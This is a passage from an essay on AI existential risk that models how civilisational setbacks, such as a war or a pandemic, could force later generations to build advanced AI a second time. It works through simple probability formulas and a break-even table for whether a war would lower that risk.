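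Several people who commented on MacAskill's argument were more hopeful. One thought that the most important ideas about AI would fit into a small book. Another pointed out that people can preserve data by repeatedly copying it to new disks, which costs almost nothing as long as some computers work. Historians would be fascinated by a lost civilisation more advanced than their own, and investors would pay well to learn which of its inventions had succeeded. People would also start out knowing that someone had built powerful AI and what had happened next, which nobody knows today.

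These replies are persuasive about knowledge in general but less so about alignment. Investors would have more reason to look for instructions for building powerful AI than for notes on making it safe. Finding only the instructions would make the second attempt more dangerous. But some of today's alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning, closely resemble the methods that make models capable, so anyone who could build advanced AI might rediscover those alignment methods too.

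MacAskill suggests a cheap remedy, which is to print the main findings on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and keep copies in several places. People could read these with simple tools. This would preserve the ideas in *Teaching Claude Why* but not the experience of the people who tested them.

### The risk of having to do it twice

MacAskill worries most about a setback after people have built superintelligence safely. A war or an engineered pandemic might then destroy the AI along with most of civilisation, and later generations would have to face the dangers of building it again.

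Let *p* be the chance of an existential catastrophe during the first attempt. The chance of surviving it is then 1 − *p*. Let *q* be the chance that the survivors later suffer a setback large enough to make them start again, and let *p*₂ be the rerun risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe when they develop advanced AI again. The chance of surviving the first attempt, suffering a setback and failing the second time is the product of the three. Adding the chance of failing the first time gives the total risk:

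total risk = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*₂

Suppose *p* is 20%, *q* is 10% and *p*₂ is 25%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 end in catastrophe on the first attempt. Of the other 800, 80 suffer a setback, and 20 of those end in catastrophe on the second attempt. In total, 220 futures end in catastrophe, or 22%.

MacAskill suspects that the present world is handling AI unusually well, though by a low standard, and so expects a second attempt to be riskier than the first. A later society might have worse government and fewer easily accessible resources, including coal. In MacAskill's example, the first attempt carries a 5% risk, and there is a 10% chance of a setback followed by a second attempt with a 20% risk. The possible second attempt then adds about 2 percentage points, or two-fifths of the original risk.

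Nuclear war also looks more important under this model. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the direct risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. If there were also a 5% chance of a nuclear war after superintelligence that forced people to develop it again, and a 10% chance of catastrophe when they did, this would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk.

Civilisation could suffer several setbacks. If every attempt carries the same risk *p* and the same chance *q* of a later setback, the eventual risk is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* at 20% and *q* at 10%, it is 21.7%, only slightly above the risk of a single attempt. With *q* at 50%, it is 33%.

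The main objection to the model is that risk may not repeat in this way. A fair coin that lands heads is still as likely to land tails on the next toss. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, one toss reveals the result of every later toss. Alignment could be like the second coin, with today's approach either always working on superintelligence or never working. A civilisation that had succeeded with it once would then succeed with it again. MacAskill accepts that this makes the rerun risk from AI lower than the simple model implies.

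The risks of successive attempts to build advanced AI may be partly correlated. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is fairly easy and each attempt carries a 5% risk, and a 30% chance that it is hard and each attempt carries a 55% risk. The average risk of the first attempt is then 20%. Surviving it would be evidence that alignment is fairly easy, which would lower the estimated risk of a second attempt under similar conditions to about 13%.

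Similar reasoning applies to the methods developers use to prevent harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the common strategy of combining several imperfect techniques in case some fail. If three techniques each have an unrelated 20% chance of failing, all three fail only 0.8% of the time. If the same weakness defeats all three, they fail together 20% of the time. In that case, one success would show that the weakness was probably absent, so a second attempt with the same techniques would be much safer than the first.

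But later generations might not use the same techniques, or might use them less carefully. An earlier success would show that alignment is possible, but that would do little to help developers who no longer knew how it was done.

### A war before superintelligence

A war over who will build superintelligence would come before the first attempt, so the survivors would lack the reassurance of having succeeded once. Let *p*₁ be the risk of an AI catastrophe if there is no war, *p*₂ the risk if survivors rebuild advanced AI after one, and *r* the chance that they refrain permanently. The AI risk after a war is (1 − *r*) × *p*₂, which is lower than *p*₁ only if *r* is greater than 1 − *p*₁/*p*₂.

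With *p*₁ at 20% and *p*₂ at 25%, the delay lowers the risk from AI only if the chance of lasting restraint is above 20%. At 20%, the survivors would rebuild in 80% of cases and face a 25% risk when they did, so the total risk would also be 20%. The table shows the chance of lasting restraint needed to break even under other assumptions. For *p*₁, it uses the same 20% and Greenblatt's estimates for Plan A (7%) and Plan D (45%). The values of *p*₂ are illustrative.

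| Risk if survivors rebuild | No war, 7% risk | No war, 20% risk | No war, 45% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 53% | None needed | None needed |
| 25% | 72% | 20% | None needed |
| 40% | 83% | 50% | None needed |
| 60% | 88% | 67% | 25% |

This calculation counts only the risk from AI, not the deaths and other damage the war would cause, so a lower AI risk would not mean that the world was better off. "None needed" means only that, on those assumptions, the second attempt would be less dangerous than the first even if the survivors were certain to rebuild.

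Whether a war would lower AI risk depends heavily on what would have happened in peacetime. If governments were about to agree on a slowdown like Plan A, a war would destroy a good chance of solving alignment, and AI risk would fall only if the survivors were very likely to refrain from rebuilding advanced AI. If companies were going to keep racing, the war would interrupt a much more dangerous course. But a war that grew out of that race might make the next race worse, which would raise *p*₂ as well.

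The effect of a delay also depends on how difficult alignment is. If it is easy, both *p*₁ and *p*₂ are low and a delay makes little difference. If it is impossible, both are high and only lasting restraint would help. The conditions of the delay matter most between these extremes. *Different senses of alignment by default* describes one such case, in which alignment is possible only with substantial funding, regulation and coordination between laboratories and governments. A great-power war would make all three harder to provide.

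Restraint that ended after 30 years would count as rebuilding in this model, although 30 peaceful years of research could make *p*₂ much lower. Partial restraint could make *p*₂ higher, because if the governments most afraid of AI kept their promises and the others did not, the first to build superintelligence would be one that took the danger less seriously.

Permanent restraint is also a demanding standard because it could fail in any year. With a 3% chance of a breach each year, a ban would have a 22% chance of lasting 50 years and a 5% chance of lasting a century. For a ban to have a 20% chance of lasting a century, the yearly chance of a breach would have to stay below about 1.6%. A ban that lasted longer might end because people forgot about it. MacAskill imagines a society that gives up advanced AI after a series of frightening accidents, then slowly loses its population, industries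 and technical knowledge. Several centuries later, its descendants recover and have to face advanced AI again.
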